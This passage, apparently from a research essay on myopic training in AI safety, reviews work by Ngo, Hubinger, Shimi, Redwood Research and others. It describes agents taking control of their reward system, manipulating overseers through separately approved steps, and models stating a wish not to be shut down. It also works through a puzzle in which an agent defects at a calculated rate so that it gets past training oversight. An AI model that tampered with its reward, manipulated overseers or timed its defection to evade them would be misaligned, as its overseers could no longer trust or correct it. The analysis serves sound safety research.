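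An agent could also cooperate with itself within a single episode, for example by using several actions to take control of the reward system. At the last step, it would have no selfish reason to reward the earlier actions, and foreseeing this, it would have no reason to help at the earlier steps. It would also risk getting caught at each step, and so would do better to leave the work to other steps. Redwood Research doesn't find these obstacles very reassuring, because an agent that controls the reward system gives up almost nothing by rewarding earlier actions. Even slight concern for those actions could therefore be enough to make the scheme work.

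### Steps that an overseer approves one at a time

In Ngo's example of the novel that contains propaganda, a supervisor who forecasts the finished book may be swayed by it and give the first paragraph too much approval. Ngo adds that this approval strengthens the reasoning that produced the paragraph, which was a plan to influence the supervisor. Training on single paragraphs could then teach the agent to manipulate people over many paragraphs.

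The problem gets worse if the supervisor waits for the finished book before rating each paragraph, because every paragraph that helped to sway the supervisor then earns extra approval, just as it would earn credit under ordinary training. Shah accepted that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions should judge the agent before it has taken that many.

Turner replied that a dangerous plan needs many separate judgements to go wrong in the same direction. If an overseer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving each step of a ten-step plan, it will approve all ten about once in ten billion attempts. Ngo answered that the judgements are not independent, because each depends on a forecast of the same outcome. If all ten approvals depend on one forecast that is wrong 10% of the time, the overseer will approve the whole plan 10% of the time. Turner also doubted that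 the manipulation would amount to seeking power, since an agent can mislead an overseer without gaining power.

The loan experiment gives Ngo some support. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a frozen model's decisions, the agent learned to sway the model with gloomy summaries. But the manipulation happened within a single step, and nobody has shown an agent doing this through a series of separately approved steps over a long task.

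### What language models compute for later words

Next-word prediction isn't entirely short-sighted, although it seems to have the shortest possible horizon. A transformer, the usual network behind language models, reuses its calculations at one word when it predicts later words. Training adjusts those calculations to improve all the later predictions that use them. As Carlsmith warns, treating each word as a separate episode would therefore be misleading about what training encourages.

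*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compared ordinary training with a version in which errors on later words could not adjust the calculations at earlier ones. On an artificial task, there was clear evidence that ordinary models compute information that is useless for the current word but helps with later ones. On natural text, most of the information that helped with later words seemed to be useful for the current word anyway, though computation specifically for later words increased with model size.

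*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the last word of a line in advance and wrote the line to end with it. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, the model had internal activity corresponding to "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

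Planning a rhyme is still different from caring about what happens after the poem. When a model first learns from text, the documents are already written, so its predictions can't change what comes next. Suppose a sentence is followed by a passage that is easy to predict 40% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. The model scores best by predicting those probabilities, and can't improve its score by favouring the easy passage. This training therefore rewards a model for preparing for later words, but not for steering towards words that are easier to predict.

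When the model writes its own text, its choices affect what follows, and reinforcement learning can reward it for using that influence. But a model can plan how a reply will end without having any preference about what the reader does next week. A test for such a preference would have to let the model choose whether to do worse at its current task to bring about an effect after the task is over.

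### What models say and choose about the future

Researchers have more often asked models directly about their preferences. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate large sets of such questions. Some models' answers favored giving up a short-term gain for a larger long-term one. Most of the related tendencies the researchers measured, such as a stated wish not to be shut down, were stronger in larger models and in models with more training on human feedback.

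These results may not show that short-horizon training produces far-sighted agents, because the models may only have learned that people approve of patience. Feedback training usually scores one reply at a time, so a patient answer earned a good rating at once, whether or not the model would ever give anything up for a later gain. The reward model that scored the replies often favoured such answers even more strongly than the trained models did.

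In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models choices between money now and other sums later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's choices better than the constant discount factor of standard reinforcement learning. A simple hyperbolic curve might, for example, give a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Someone with these weights takes $100 now over $150 in a year, but prefers $150 in eleven years to $100 in ten. People often show the same pattern, so the model may have picked it up from their writing. The result concerns hypothetical sums of money and doesn't show what the model would sacrifice for its own future.

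Redwood Research proposes a test in which developers give a model real control of its own training inside an isolated system and tell it honestly what they are doing. A model that wants only its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, even if its developers will then decline to release it, while a model that cares about its future influence should refrain from doing so. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who train against the result may just teach the model not to believe it. A small long-term motive would also be hard to detect, because the immediate reward would outweigh it.

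### A decision rule that ignores influence on others

Since training cannot guarantee a short-sighted agent, some researchers have tried to specify one directly. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger wrote with Mark Xu, suggests a "dumb decision theory" for cases involving copies and simulations. An agent that followed it would always defect against copies of itself and never doubt which agent it was. It would never turn itself into a different kind of agent or create a different kind of agent.

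Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its actions cause, meets most of these requirements. It fails the last one because other kinds of agents do better in some of these situations, so a causal agent has a reason to become one of them. It also allows deception whenever deception causes a better result.

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), by Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger, changes the rule to remove that reason for deception. The L stands for "lonely". Before deciding, the agent takes its causal model of the situation and cuts the last link in every path from its own decision to another agent's decision. It counts its future selves as other agents. In effect, it assumes that others will act on a fixed expectation of what it will do, whatever it actually does.

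One of their test problems shows the effect. An agent passes a training point and then a deployment point, but cannot tell which one it is at. If it defects in training, it gains 1, and the overseer stops it. If it cooperates there, it moves on to deployment, where defecting gains 4 and cooperating gains nothing. Suppose it defects with probability d at each point. Its expected gain is

d + 4d(1 − d)

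which is highest at d = 5/8, where it comes to about 1.56. An agent that always defects gets only 1. The best plan therefore gets past the overseer three times in eight. (Shimi and Hubinger give a defection rate of 1/3, which is the answer to a well-known version of the puzzle with different payoffs.) With ten deployment points instead of one, the best value of d falls to about a quarter, so the agent passes training about three times in four.

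An LCDT agent assumes that its action has no influence on the overseer. It therefore expects its choice to make no difference in training, and expects to gain 4 by defecting in deployment. As a result, it always defects, and the overseer catches it at the first opportunity. The agent still has the bad motive but has no reason to hide it. LCDT doesn't solve the separate problem of what the developers should do after they catch it.

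LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent has no reason to ask a person to open a door, because it assumes that the request won't change what the person does. It also has no reason to seek a human overseer's approval, because it treats the rating as fixed. Human approval, which is central to MONA, therefore could not guide the agent's choices, though a score that a program calculates from its output still could.

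Readers raised further objections:

- **The burnt kite.** Someone is flying a kite, and the agent considers burning it. Suppose it had put the chance of doing so at 10%. It must then predict the person's behaviour as if the kite were still 90% likely to exist, even once it has decided to burn it. Its model might contain a person holding a string with nothing on the end. Hubinger accepted this, because the distortion affects only decisions and the agent can still learn from an accurate model. But the agent might also delete itself to save disk space, on the assumption that its future self will carry on regardless.
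- **The rewired buttons.** The agent predicts that a person will press button B and secretly gives B the effect of button A. It has not influenced the person's choice, but it has changed what the choice does. Shimi replied that the agent would have no reason to conceal the rewiring. The reader who raised the case feared that overseers would train away the tricks they noticed and leave the rest.
- **Plans with several steps.** If the agent assumes that it will do nothing after the present moment, it can't plan or even think a problem through in stages. If it assumes that it will carry on sensibly, it can start a factory now and expect its later self to run it, as long as no other agent's decision comes in between. Long-term planning has then returned.

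LCDT also depends on the agent recognising other agents. An agent that modelled a person as a collection of moving parts that make no decisions would cut no links and could freely deceive that person. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the agent to use people's own notion of an agent, which tends to include too many things rather than too few.

### Hubinger and his critics

Shimi and Hubinger wanted LCDT agents to work out what answer a trustworthy process would give, and didn't expect them to do much in the world directly. Their usual example is HCH, an imagined arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies. The agent's goal would be to give the answer closest to HCH's. Because HCH would reason about events years ahead, the agent could do so too, without aiming to bring any of them about.

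In a 2021 discussion, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that this avoids the problem. He argued that if people want a design for a system of tiny machines that has to work over hours and days, whatever produces a successful design has to choose it for its effects over that time, whether or not the parts doing the work are individually short-sighted. Another critic argued that an agent that accurately copies a far-sighted process also copies any dangerous tendencies, while one that copies it less accurately may lose the ability that people wanted.

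Hubinger's answer was to imitate only a process that wouldn't deceive anyone. An efficient imitator of HCH would still be useful, because running HCH itself would take far too many copies of a person. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently faithful copies of a person would arrive years too late, and that imperfect ones would become deadly if they did enough work. Hubinger accepted this as an objection to training a model on imitation and just hoping that it ends up aiming to imitate. Hubinger's proposal was instead to find a class of agents that actually have that aim, and to check throughout training that the model still belongs to it.

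Ngo asked why a model that learns to imitate HCH wouldn't just adopt HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would probably not produce the right goal. The plan needed the checks for that reason, and Hubinger expected them to be the hardest part. Several critics had a more basic objection. They thought that an agent that reasons powerfully about consequences but uses the results only to choose the right output was possible in principle but very unlikely to emerge from training.

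Hubinger also conceded that HCH was probably not capable enough for the most important tasks and that the eventual solution would probably not look much like LCDT. The exchange therefore leaves open whether a short-sighted goal can direct far-sighted reasoning in a system that people could train in practice.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* (2026) proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from models that pursue only near-term reward. Suppose a question will be settled in three years. The developers ask the model to predict the forecast it will give a year from now, and score it when that year is over. They repeat this the next year, and score the last forecast against the real outcome. If the final forecasts are accurate, the model has an incentive to make each earlier one accurate too, much as Q-learning passes a later reward back one step at a time. But a model could also score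 well by making its next forecast easier to predict, for instance if it later reads its earlier forecast and repeats it.
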